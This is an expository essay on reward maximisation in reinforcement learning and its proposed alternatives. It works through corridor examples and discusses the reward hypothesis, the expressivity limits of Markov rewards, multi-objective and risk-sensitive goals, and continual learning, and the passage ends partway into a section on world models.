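# Can reinforcement learning be replaced by learning from consequences? Reward maximisation and its alternatives

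## Reward, consequences and what replacing reinforcement learning would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to pick actions that earn it as much reward as possible over time. The reward is just a number the program receives after each step. The field grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the engineering of control systems, and students still start with its classical equations. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with them and covers the training of reasoning language models much later.

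Critics of reinforcement learning object to its use of reward. They point out that babies learn to reach and walk without anyone scoring their attempts, and argue that a machine should also be able to learn solely from the consequences of its actions. Whether this is a real alternative or the same method under another name depends on what reward does in the standard theory.

### The standard model

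The learner is the *agent*, and what it acts on is its *environment*. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. A *consequence* is what the agent observes after it acts, before anything has judged it good or bad. For example, a robot that turns its wheels may observe that it is half a metre further on. An *evaluation* is anything in a system that marks some consequences as better than others, such as a goal, a preference or a level at which some quantity should stay. *Reward* is a particularly limited kind of evaluation, a single number per step.

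The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, and the rule may include chance. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Without it, an agent that earned +1 at every step forever and one that earned +2 would both have infinite returns, so their returns could not be used to rank them. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 20. The aim of training is to maximise the expected return.

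A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect from each state. Value is easy to confuse with reward. A doorway may give no reward itself but have a high value because it leads to a room that does. An agent that chose by immediate reward alone would have no reason to go through it.

A *Markov decision process* combines these pieces. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that transition, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that still affects the future. A rolling ball's state must therefore include its velocity as well as its position, because position alone leaves out which way the ball is moving.

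The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, and the *Bellman equation* makes that dependence exact. For an agent that always acts as well as possible it reads

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: take the best available action, add the reward it brings to the discounted value of wherever it leads, and average over the possible outcomes. For an agent with some fixed policy, an average over that policy's own choices replaces the maximum. There is one such equation for every state. With a finite number of states and γ below 1, the whole set has exactly one solution.

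### A corridor with five cells

For example, a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It can move one cell left or right, and its moves never fail. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the charger in cell 5 and −1 for reaching the hot plate in cell 1. Reaching either one ends the episode (one complete run). All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

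From cell 4 the best move is right, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, so the cell's optimal value is 1. From cell 3 the best move leads to cell 4 and gives no reward, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cell 2 is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is high even though cell 2 is next to the hot plate, because a robot that behaves optimally will walk away from the plate. A state's value always depends on how the robot behaves, so for a robot that flipped a coin at every step, the values would instead be 0.5 in cell 4, 0 in cell 3 and −0.5 in cell 2.

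This calculation used the layout of the corridor. *Temporal-difference learning* does without the layout and corrects one estimate after each step that the agent actually takes:

V(s) ← V(s) + α ( r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ).

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate of the state's value, V(s), and a newer estimate, r + γ V(s′), made one step later using one more piece of experience. The learning rate α sets how far V(s) moves toward the newer estimate.

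Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot follows the path 3, 4, 5. The move from 3 to 4 earns no reward and leads to a cell with an estimate of 0, so the estimate for cell 3 stays at 0. The move from 4 to 5 earns a reward of 1, and the estimate for cell 4 moves halfway there, to 0.5. When the robot repeats the path, the move from 3 to 4 leads to a cell with an estimate of 0.5. The target is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for cell 3 moves halfway there, to 0.225. The estimate for cell 4 then rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

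| Estimate | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first pass | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the second pass | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After many passes | near 0.9 | near 1 |

The charger's effect on the estimates spreads backwards by one cell per pass. The estimate for cell 3 rose on the second pass, although the robot received no reward for leaving cell 3. It rose because the robot observed that moving right led to cell 4, and the estimate for cell 4 already reflected an earlier reward.

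*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly and need not compare the values of actions. The policy has parameters θ (in a neural network, the connection weights) that fix the probability of each action. After a trial, the method moves the parameters in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, by an amount proportional to the return G that followed: θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Suppose that in cell 3 the robot moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that θ starts at 0, so this probability is 50%. The gradient for a move to the right is then 0.5. The path 3, 4, 5 has a return of 0.9 from cell 3, so with α = 1 it raises θ to 0.45 and the probability of moving right to about 61%. The path 3, 2, 1 has a return of −0.9, which would make the move left less probable and so raise θ by the same amount. Averaged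 over many trials, these steps move the policy towards a higher expected return.

### The debt to control theory

Scoring a whole course of behaviour with one number is older than machine learning. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked on what engineers came to call optimal control, the problem of steering a system so that some measure of its behaviour over time is as large, or as small, as possible. His method, *dynamic programming*, solves what is now called the Bellman equation, and he introduced the Markov decision process as the version of the problem with separate steps and an element of chance. The corridor values above were calculated by hand using dynamic programming, working backwards from the charger. The method requires the transition probabilities, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, a problem Bellman called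 the curse of dimensionality.

For decades few people connected this with learning. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) argued for the connection to control engineers in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. They divided control problems into tracking and optimal control. In tracking, a controller keeps a system close to a given reference, as a thermostat keeps a room close to a set temperature. In optimal control, the controller maximises or minimises a quantity, and there need not be any reference. Most methods for controlling a system without a detailed and accurate model dealt with tracking, which was easier to analyse and gave more reliable controllers.

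Sutton and colleagues thought that finding the reference may be the hardest part of a tracking problem. Nobody can write down in advance how each limb of a two-legged robot should move at each instant. It is much easier to specify that the robot should go forward, keep its balance and not damage itself. This is a serious argument for a scalar objective, because the designer of a walking machine has to specify something, and a score may be the minimum that is sufficient. Anyone who proposes to drop the scalar needs to answer this argument.

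They also distinguished indirect methods, which first estimate a model of the system and then compute a control rule from it, from direct methods, which skip the model. Their example of a direct method was Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. It estimates a number Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, which is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. In cell 3 of the corridor, the true figures are 0.9 for a move to the right and 0.729 for a move to the left, after which the robot would have to turn round. The agent needs only to pick the action with the larger number. Each update uses one observed state, action, reward and next state, much as in temporal-difference learning, but takes the highest Q in the next state as that state's value.

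Watkins proved that these estimates converge to the true ones, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. The proof covers estimates stored in a table. Sutton and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how far such guarantees extended to neural networks, or even to much simpler approximations.

Reinforcement learning and optimal control both optimise a scalar that accumulates over time. Control engineers usually minimise a cost and reinforcement learners maximise a reward, but changing the sign turns one into the other. The two fields differ mainly in whether the dynamics are known. Classical dynamic programming starts from a full description of the system, while a reinforcement learner typically starts from experience. This distinction isn't strict. Sutton's Dyna architecture, for example, learns a model from experience, then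 practises on steps simulated by the model. The overlap between the fields is also reflected in the title of a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*.

Critics are therefore right that reward maximisation came to artificial intelligence from engineering, but that does not make it wrong for machines or animals. A critic who rejects reward in favour of "control theory" has to say which control theory, since much of that subject consists of optimising a scalar.

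### Learning from consequences is not the alternative

The phrase "learning from consequences" cannot distinguish reinforcement learning from a rival, because it is already used to describe reinforcement learning. Barto (2003) used it as the heading for an explanation of how reinforcement learning works in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*. Bista lists how a system should learn from consequences among the field's central questions. Introductions to the subject often open with an infant waving its arms as an example of such learning.

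Sutton and colleagues described the basic idea of reinforcement learning as making an action more likely if a satisfactory or improved state of affairs follows it, and added in brackets "as determined in some clearly defined way". There is general agreement that actions have effects and that a learner should take notice of them. Nearly everything in dispute concerns the bracketed phrase, which requires a clear way to determine what counts as satisfactory or improved.

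The corridor shows why the brackets cannot stay empty. If we swap the two rewards but keep the cells and moves the same, the hot plate gives +1 and the charger −1, which might suit a robot whose job is to inspect hot plates. Every action still has the same effect on the robot's position, so an agent that had learned to predict its own movements perfectly would have learned exactly the same thing in both corridors. Yet the best policy is now to go left instead of right. The robot therefore needs more than knowledge of what it *can* bring about to determine what it should bring about.

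The heat the robot senses is a consequence, but a temperature reading alone does not give it a reason to retreat. Something in the robot has to make it retreat when the reading is high, and that mechanism is an evaluation, whether or not anyone calls it a reward.

In his diagrams, Barto called this component the *critic*, meaning whatever process observes what the controller did and what followed, and sends back a judgement. He pointed out that the critic must also have access to the command the controller was carrying out, because the same movement can succeed under one command and fail under another. For example, a hand that stops ten centimetres to the left of a cup has done badly if the command was to grasp the cup, but well if it was to pick up the spoon beside it.

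His example of reaching also shows that a program can learn from the same consequence through different kinds of evaluation, not all of which are rewards. Suppose a program controls an arm and the hand misses its target. The learner could use the *vector* from the hand to the target, which gives the direction and size of the miss. But the vector is in spatial coordinates and the program's outputs set the forces at the joints, so the learner also needs a model that translates one into the other. The learner could instead use a *score*, which is a reward. Barto described a system, built by Lipitkas and colleagues, in which the score was highest when the hand stopped at the target, and fell with the hand's distance from the target and its speed as it went past. The system varied six settings at random, kept what scored well, and reached with reasonable accuracy after a few thousand movements,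 even for targets on which it had not practised. It needed no model of the arm, but it needed a lot of practice because a score carries less information than a vector.

### Three different claims

People who say that reinforcement learning can be replaced tend to mean that learning can do without one of three things: a reward supplied from outside, any scalar evaluation, or maximisation. People who disagree about replacing it often misunderstand each other because they have different meanings in mind.

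*No reward from outside.* This is the mildest claim, and much of reinforcement learning already accepts it. Barto thought that most evaluative feedback in motor learning is probably intrinsic, meaning that the learner derives it from its own sensations, such as the feel of a good grasp. The formal model allows this because it defines "outside the agent" as whatever the agent cannot change at will, not as whatever is outside its body. A robot's motors, its battery gauge and the circuit that computes its reward therefore all count as part of the environment, even if they are inside the robot.

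The psychologist Wörgötter, in *Actor-Critic Models of Animal Control*, argued that even if the reward is generated inside the agent, a designer still has to decide what counts as rewarding. For an animal, the value of food depends on how full, tired and frightened it is. A designer can partly address this by including hunger and fatigue in the state, but must still specify correctly how the reward depends on them. Wörgötter is surely right that a badly chosen reward can teach the wrong behaviour. His objection that a single reward for winning would make chess unacceptably slow to learn has held up less well. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by learning from the results of its own games, though it also had the rules and a search procedure.

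Some systems learn from consequences without any scalar evaluation. The arm that learns from an error vector is a modest example, and Wörgötter described a more radical one. His robot starts with a reflex: when its touch sensor meets an obstacle, it backs away. It also has a range finder, whose signals at first have no influence on the motors. A range-finder signal arrives shortly before each collision, and a filter stretches it out in time. The learning rule strengthens an input when its filtered activity coincides with a rise in the motor output. After enough collisions, the range finder triggers the avoidance movement before the robot touches the obstacle. The touch signals then stop, and so does the learning. "Rewards do not exist in this scheme," Wörgötter wrote, and he called the feedback non-evaluative.

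The first half of that seems right, since no number scores the robot's behaviour and no part of it estimates a return. The second half holds only in a narrow sense. In the same article, Wörgötter explained that the evaluation is implicit in the sign of the reflex, meaning whether the robot moves towards or away from what it touches. The builder chose that sign, and if it were reversed, the same learning rule would work on a built-in attraction to obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn useful behaviour without a scalar reward, but also that an evaluation can still be built into the design where it is easy to miss.

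A system could have a score without trying to maximise it. A robot in the corridor might accept any route with a return of at least 0.5. It would then accept the indirect path 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, whose return is 0.729, and have no reason to look for the direct one. Reinforcement learning is closer to this in practice than in theory. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that it usually matters more for a system to keep improving than to reach the optimum. Still, reinforcement learning methods aim at the maximum even when they fall short of it, which makes them different from a method without that aim.

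Wörgötter made the second sort of proposal, which was to minimise disturbance instead of maximising return. The two can often be made formally equivalent by changing a sign, but he was concerned with how their solutions differ. The maximum of a return is often a single point, while many behaviours may leave a system equally undisturbed, and he expected learning to be faster and less likely to get stuck when any of them is acceptable. In the corridor, a robot that only has to avoid the hot plate can stay anywhere from cell 2 to cell 5. That makes its problem easier, but nothing draws it to the charger, so somebody has to add a second objective if its battery matters.

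The three claims are independent. A robot that computes a score from its own sensors and maximises it has no outside reward, but is an ordinary reinforcement learner in every other respect. An arm that corrects its aim using an error vector has no scalar, but may well depend on a teacher for the target. The corridor robot that settles for 0.5 does not maximise, but it still uses a scalar from an outside source. Evidence for one claim, whether from an infant or a machine, therefore does not support the other two.

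All of these systems need an evaluation of some kind to work, so anyone assessing a proposed replacement for reinforcement learning should ask where its evaluation comes from. The corridor robot's comes from a programmer who wrote +1 beside the charger, and Wörgötter's robot's comes from an engineer who wired in a retreat reflex. For an animal's reflexes, the source would be natural selection.

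## Which goals can be written as a reward

The corridor robot's evaluation is a reward and the reflex robot's is not, but many reinforcement learning researchers would regard this as only a difference in notation. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*: everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. If that is true, giving an agent a preference or a level to maintain is just another way of giving it a reward.

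*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a stronger claim. It proposes that intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence, serves to maximise reward, and that a powerful enough agent learning by trial and error could therefore amount to artificial general intelligence. In one of its examples, a kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness. To maximise that reward, the robot has to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are kept and encourage small children to make less mess.

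Sutton's hypothesis is about goals, while the later thesis is about where abilities come from. The hypothesis could be true and the thesis false, since a reward might capture a goal correctly and still be one that no agent manages to learn from. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the hypothesis still matters so much. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right and every goal can be written as a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

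### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues wanted to find out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treated a goal as a preference between *histories*, where a history is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Because most environments involve chance, the preference also has to cover gambles over histories. They then asked whether there is a reward whose expected sum ranks every pair of policies in the same order as the preference does. They wanted this reward to be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the agent's latest step.

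They answered that such a reward exists if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

*Completeness* requires either a preference or indifference between any two gambles, so having no view violates it. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy can't be compared has an incomplete preference, and writing a reward would force them to set an exchange rate between the two. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives a more everyday example of two things that may be hard to compare, a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Completeness seems to me the easiest of the five to reject reasonably.

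*Transitivity* rules out cycles. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate must not prefer chocolate to an apple. A robot that serves a household by majority vote can easily end up with a cycle, although Bowling and colleagues thought that no coherent goal could involve one. If one person ranks apple, banana, chocolate, another ranks banana, chocolate, apple, and a third ranks chocolate, apple, banana, the apple beats the banana, the banana beats the chocolate, and the chocolate beats the apple, each by two votes to one.

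*Independence* means that mixing each of two gambles with the same third outcome must not change which is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

*Continuity* requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

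Goals with a constraint can break both independence and continuity. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. Any option that fails this test is worse than any option that passes. A fast trip earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, and a slow trip earns 0 and scores +1.

| Choice | Expected earnings | Expected safety score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
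| Fast for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half fast, half slow | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Quarter fast, three-quarters slow | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Slow for certain | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Going fast half the time and slow the other half is better than always going fast, which fails the test. Mixing each option equally with always going slow reverses this order, which violates independence. The first option then goes fast a quarter of the time and earns 0.25, while the second goes fast half the time, passes the test and earns 0.5.

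For continuity, take half fast as the best option, slow as the middle one and fast for certain as the worst. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the slow trip. No such mixture exists, because adding even a tiny chance of the worst option to the best one pushes the safety score below zero, which makes the mixture worse than the slow trip. The example in Bowling and colleagues has the same structure. The argument needs a third outcome that fails the constraint, but the one in their printed continuity case passes it by their own figures.

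The fifth condition is their own, and concerns time. Let *t* be a single step of experience, let A and B be two possible futures, and let *u* measure how good a history is. Then

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · ( u(A) − u(B) ),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but may not do anything else to it. In particular, it must not reverse it. When γ(t) is 1, an agent with an equal chance of two futures does not care which of them the step delays.

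A robot that looks after a plant can break this condition. Suppose the plant needs water on either Monday or Tuesday, but not both, and the robot's state contains only the day. Whether the robot should water the plant on Tuesday depends on whether it did on Monday. But a Markov reward for Tuesday has to favour either watering or not watering, whatever happened on Monday.

When a preference meets all five conditions, the theorem gives a reward r(t) such that

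u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every history h. This is the same recursion as in the Bellman equation, except that the discount can vary from step to step. A discount of 0 ends an episode, and a discount of 1 throughout gives a plain sum. The preference therefore determines the discounting as well as the reward, so the designer has no free choice of it. A preference that meets just the first four conditions still has a reward of a sort, namely the rise in *u* that each step brings, but calculating it may require a complete memory of everything that has happened.

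People often violate these conditions, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in decades of experiments. Bowling and colleagues replied to this objection that having a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it. Their reply is fair for a designer who has a rational goal in mind, but it also means that the theorem provides no evidence that people or animals behave as reward maximisers.

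### Moving in one direction

Two years earlier, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had approached the problem from the side of a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, but can communicate with him only through a reward. They considered three kinds of task. Alice might have a set of acceptable policies, all of which should rank above every other policy. She might have a ranking of policies, possibly with gaps, in which some are excellent, some are tolerable and some are to be avoided. Or she might rank *trajectories*, which are particular sequences of events. For example, she might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

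For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward captures. Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Alice doesn't mind which direction, so four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. The robot's state is its position.

The reason this fails is clearest if the robot may start in any cell. Suppose some reward makes all four policies optimal. Then left, right, up and down are all optimal moves in every cell, so a robot that changes direction at every step does as well as one that never turns. The reward can't penalise a turn, because the robot's position does not record which way it was moving before.

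Some of their other counterexamples are less troubling. In one, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues pointed out that the two policies lead to the same outcomes, so under their definition nobody can have a goal that distinguishes them. I think they are right to set that example aside, but the robot that must not turn is different because anyone watching could tell whether it had succeeded.

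To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 for each setting, mostly in small environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want from machines, so the exact proportions matter little, but the results show that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived puzzles.

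The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, either constructs a reward that captures the task or shows that none exists. The algorithm calculates how often each policy visits each state, then uses linear programming to look for rewards that rank the good policies above the rest. The paper tests this on a standard grid with a goal and a fire, in which the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. Q-learning exactly matched the very cautious behaviour chosen as acceptable when it was trained with the constructed reward, but only came close with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

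The algorithm needs to know the environment, however. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. If Alice isn't sure which environment Bob will end up in, she may be unable to express what she wants as a reward.

### Several objectives, and risk

Silver and colleagues had anticipated some of this, writing that a scalar reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations are too limited. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Somebody who wants a reasonable result on both will choose the third, but no weighting selects it. With weights that add up to 1, it always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

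Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several objectives, then a weighted sum of the individual rewards reproduces it too. Markov rewards therefore can't express a ranking that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes maximising the worst of several scores, counting how many scores pass a threshold, and putting safety first while using speed only to break ties. In practice, a very large weight on safety may still pick out the best policy. But a robot rarely finds the best policy, and Skalse and Abate argued that the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly, since the robot will probably end up with one of those.

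Their result on risk is similar. Most people would rather have a certain 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The certain 5 then scores about 2.24, and the gamble averages about 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return across all conceivable trajectories. A new reward that keeps all trajectories in the same order can only stretch the return or shift it by a constant. Under a curve like the square root, the value of one more point depends on how many points the agent already has, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that number.

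Vamplew and colleagues rejected a sum of scalar rewards but kept maximisation. They wanted agents to receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and to maximise some *utility* that combines them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) supports the extra flexibility with a proof that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In most cases, the utility is itself a scalar. The main exception is strict priorities, such as safety before everything else, because no single number can represent them in general.

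They also argued that animals have many drives and that no single drive controls behaviour. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can go hungry for hours or days, so they doubted that one signal could represent both. This is good evidence that animals have several evaluations, but weaker evidence that nothing ever combines them, since a hungry animal in pain still has to choose between eating and responding to the pain.

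Separate rewards also have a practical advantage, because an agent can learn about all of them at once, whatever their current importance. If its owner later decides that energy use matters more than speed, the agent can adapt almost immediately. An agent that has only observed the weighted sum can't recover the individual rewards from it.

### Enlarging the state

When a Markov reward fails because it lacks memory, the usual fix is to add the memory to the state. The robot on the grid needs to remember only its last move. If it then gets a reward of 1 for repeating that move and 0 otherwise, the four acceptable policies get more reward than all others. The plant robot needs to remember whether it watered the plant on Monday. For a risk-averse agent, the state can include the total points so far, and the reward at each step can be the increase in the square root of that total. Ignoring discounting,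 a point is then worth 1 to an agent that has none, but only 0.24 to one that already has 4.

Storing part of the history in the state adds relatively few states if somebody knows what to remember. On a grid of 25 cells, storing the last move raises the number of states from 25 to about 100. If nobody knows, the safe choice is to store everything, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. With only four possible combinations of action and observation per step, twenty steps can produce about a trillion histories. An agent would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn their values one by one. Abel and colleagues gave this as a reason for doubting that rewards based on the whole history are a sensible target for learning.

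Some goals can't be written as a reward however much the agent remembers. Some kinds of risk aversion, for instance, violate independence, which already applies to complete histories. Suppose an agent scores a gamble by its average minus three times its variance. It prefers a certain 10 to a certain 0, so independence requires it to prefer an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 0. But it prefers the certain 0, because the coin flip scores 5 − 75 = −70. Bowling and colleagues discussed a task with a variance penalty in which a larger state makes the best policy available, but a larger state still can't make a sum of rewards rank all gambles as the penalty does.

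Another kind of goal concerns what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot that should always be able to return to its starting point. The robot doesn't have to go back, so a record of where it went doesn't show whether it obeyed. A designer with a complete map can penalise every place from which the robot couldn't return, but those penalties would be wrong in a different building. Skalse and Abate proved that any such goal can be written as a reward for each particular environment, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward works in all of them. They thought that needing the map in advance defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning.

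Machines can still learn at least some of these tasks. Researchers have built special algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some goals about what remains possible. Skalse and Abate also sketched a more general method, in which the agent estimates its expected return on each objective, combines the estimates with any smooth function, and adjusts its policy in the direction that raises the result. This is a policy-gradient method whose objective need not be a single expected return.

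### A reward that exists and a reward that teaches

People on both sides of the argument tend to confuse three different claims about a behaviour: that there is a reward under which it is optimal, that someone can write that reward down, and that the agent learned the behaviour by maximising it.

Any policy that always does the same thing in the same state is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 for each step on which the policy follows its own rule and 0 for any other step. Skalse and Abate noted that the question becomes trivial under this definition. One could equally say that a river maximises a reward for flowing downhill. This partly supports the complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that Silver and colleagues' thesis is vague, and that they support it mainly by observing that known solutions are consistent with it. If almost any behaviour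 is consistent with some reward, consistency is weak evidence. Their prediction that agents will acquire these abilities *by* learning from reward is much less trivial, and experiments can test it.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, focused on whether anyone can write the reward down. He noted that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A designer can add penalties to prevent this, but must reconsider them whenever the family gets a parakeet or has a baby. The robot also can't use trial and error to learn not to kill. Glukhov concluded that much of the intelligence in such a system comes from the person who sets the constraints.

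I find this convincing as an argument about specification. It shows that "cleanliness" is an inadequate reward for a kitchen robot, but not that every reward would be. The argument also applies to goals, since a robot with a *goal* of cleanliness could reach the same conclusion about the children.

Glukhov's arguments about people are weaker. He argued that most crime pays badly, so criminals can't be maximising reward. But this is evidence only against income as the reward. He also claimed that a reward-maximising entrepreneur would have to compute the reward function beforehand. A temporal-difference learner doesn't need to do this, because it receives each reward after acting and then adjusts its estimates. His objection that nobody starts enough companies to learn the odds this way is stronger, because trial and error works poorly for decisions that a person makes once or twice in a lifetime.

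Eli Sennesh raised a different objection in a series of debates on reinforcement learning that Hadi Vafaii organised at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Sensorimotor AI's summary, Sennesh called the reward function a deus ex machina. In his view, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that some function describes what a coherent agent does, without showing how to find that function or how a brain might implement it.

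Adam Lowet, who spoke for reinforcement learning, replied that engineers have built value functions and that they work astonishingly well. The original theory did not require that anyone be able to build one, but he argued that doing so lets researchers explain how an agent learns as well as what it chooses. Sennesh accepted this for engineering, but for science he wanted quantities with physical units that an experimenter could measure. If the only known property of a function is that it is higher when behaviour is better, an experimenter does not know what to measure.

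Anyone who knows an agent's preferences can work out its utilities by finding which gambles it values the same as a sure outcome, so Sennesh slightly overstated the case when he called the proof non-constructive. If an apple counts as 1 and chocolate as 0, and the agent values a banana the same as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, then the banana counts as 0.7. Bowling and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that turns suitable preferences into a reward. But someone must supply the preferences, and nobody has a complete list of a rat's preferences among all possible gambles on its future.

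The theorem does support him on units, though. It determines the reward only up to a positive scale factor, so doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, and an experimenter could not use preferences to work out which version to look for in the brain. If the brain does contain a reward signal, biologists will have to identify it by other means.

Lowet's reply is strong evidence that machines can learn by maximising a reward, which is the claim that matters most to engineers. But his examples start with a reward that somebody has already provided, so they do not show where an animal's reward would come from, or that every goal has one. Sennesh did not object to having a critic. His own account of foraging includes an estimate of the energy an animal gains per unit of time. When Vafaii remarked that this sounded like the value function Sennesh wanted to abolish, Sennesh cheerfully admitted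 to hypocrisy. Lowet and Sennesh therefore disagree mostly about whether an abstract reward explains anything about an animal until someone has identified it physically.

### Learning without a final answer

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan listed the reward hypothesis as one of three "dogmas", but they admitted that it hardly deserved the name and did not want to discard it. They asked researchers to remember which goals the five conditions exclude, and to be open to other ways of describing goals, such as logical formulas or constraints. They wanted to drop the other two dogmas entirely. One is the habit of modelling environments in detail while having no standard model of an agent. The other is the assumption that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. They thought learning should also include endless adaptation, with no optimal policy at the end.

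Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argued that if an agent needs to keep learning, no fixed policy can make further learning unnecessary. They therefore gave up the Markov decision process, and with it the assumption that the agent can return to situations it has already been in. They assumed only that the environment responds to each action with an observation, which may depend on the entire past.

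Without an optimal policy, they needed another standard, which they called *hindsight rationality*. At each moment, compare the return the agent can expect from there with the return it could expect if it changed its policy in some systematic way, such as always following one fixed rule. The average difference over time is the agent's *regret* for not making that change:

regret = average over time of ( expected return with the change − expected return without it ).

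An agent is hindsight rational if this regret shrinks to zero, in any environment, for every change in some chosen set.

In a variant of the five-cell corridor, someone swaps the charger and the hot plate from time to time, and we count only the moments when the robot is in cell 3. As before, heading for the charger gives a return of 0.9 and heading for the hot plate gives −0.9. If the charger is on the left 60% of the time, a robot that always goes right averages −0.18, and one that always goes left averages 0.18. The first robot's regret for not always going left is 0.36, so it hasn't adapted well enough. A robot that notices each swap quickly can do better than either fixed rule.

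If the agent acts with enough randomness, it can estimate these differences from its own experience by giving extra weight to the actions that the alternative policy would have favoured. But the standard has a serious weakness, because it evaluates an agent only in the situations it got into and doesn't account for whether a better policy would have led somewhere else. A robot that broke its wheels on the first day would soon have almost no average regret, because from then on no other policy could have done better. Bowling and Elelimy conceded that their measure can't rank agents, and that benchmarks may still have to use expected return.

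They also kept the reward. They assume that the agent's goal satisfies the five conditions, and they calculate regret from discounted sums of reward. But they gave up the idea of a best policy for the agent to find.

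## Learning what actions do before any goal is set

Swapping the charger and the hot plate in the five-cell corridor changes which way the robot should go, but not what its moves do. The robot could therefore first learn what its moves do, without any evaluation, and find out later where it should go.

To do this, an agent acts, at random if necessary, and records each transition: the state, the action and the next state. It then fits a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. If there are only a few states, the model can be a table of frequencies,

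p̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of times this led to s′. Camera images have far too many possible states for a table, so there the model is usually a neural network. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the *prediction error*, which is the difference between the next observation the model predicted and the one that came.

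The prediction error that training minimises is not a reward with the sign changed, because it measures how accurate the predictions are, not how good the consequences are. A model that correctly predicts that the robot will reach the hot plate does as well as one that correctly predicts that it will reach the charger.

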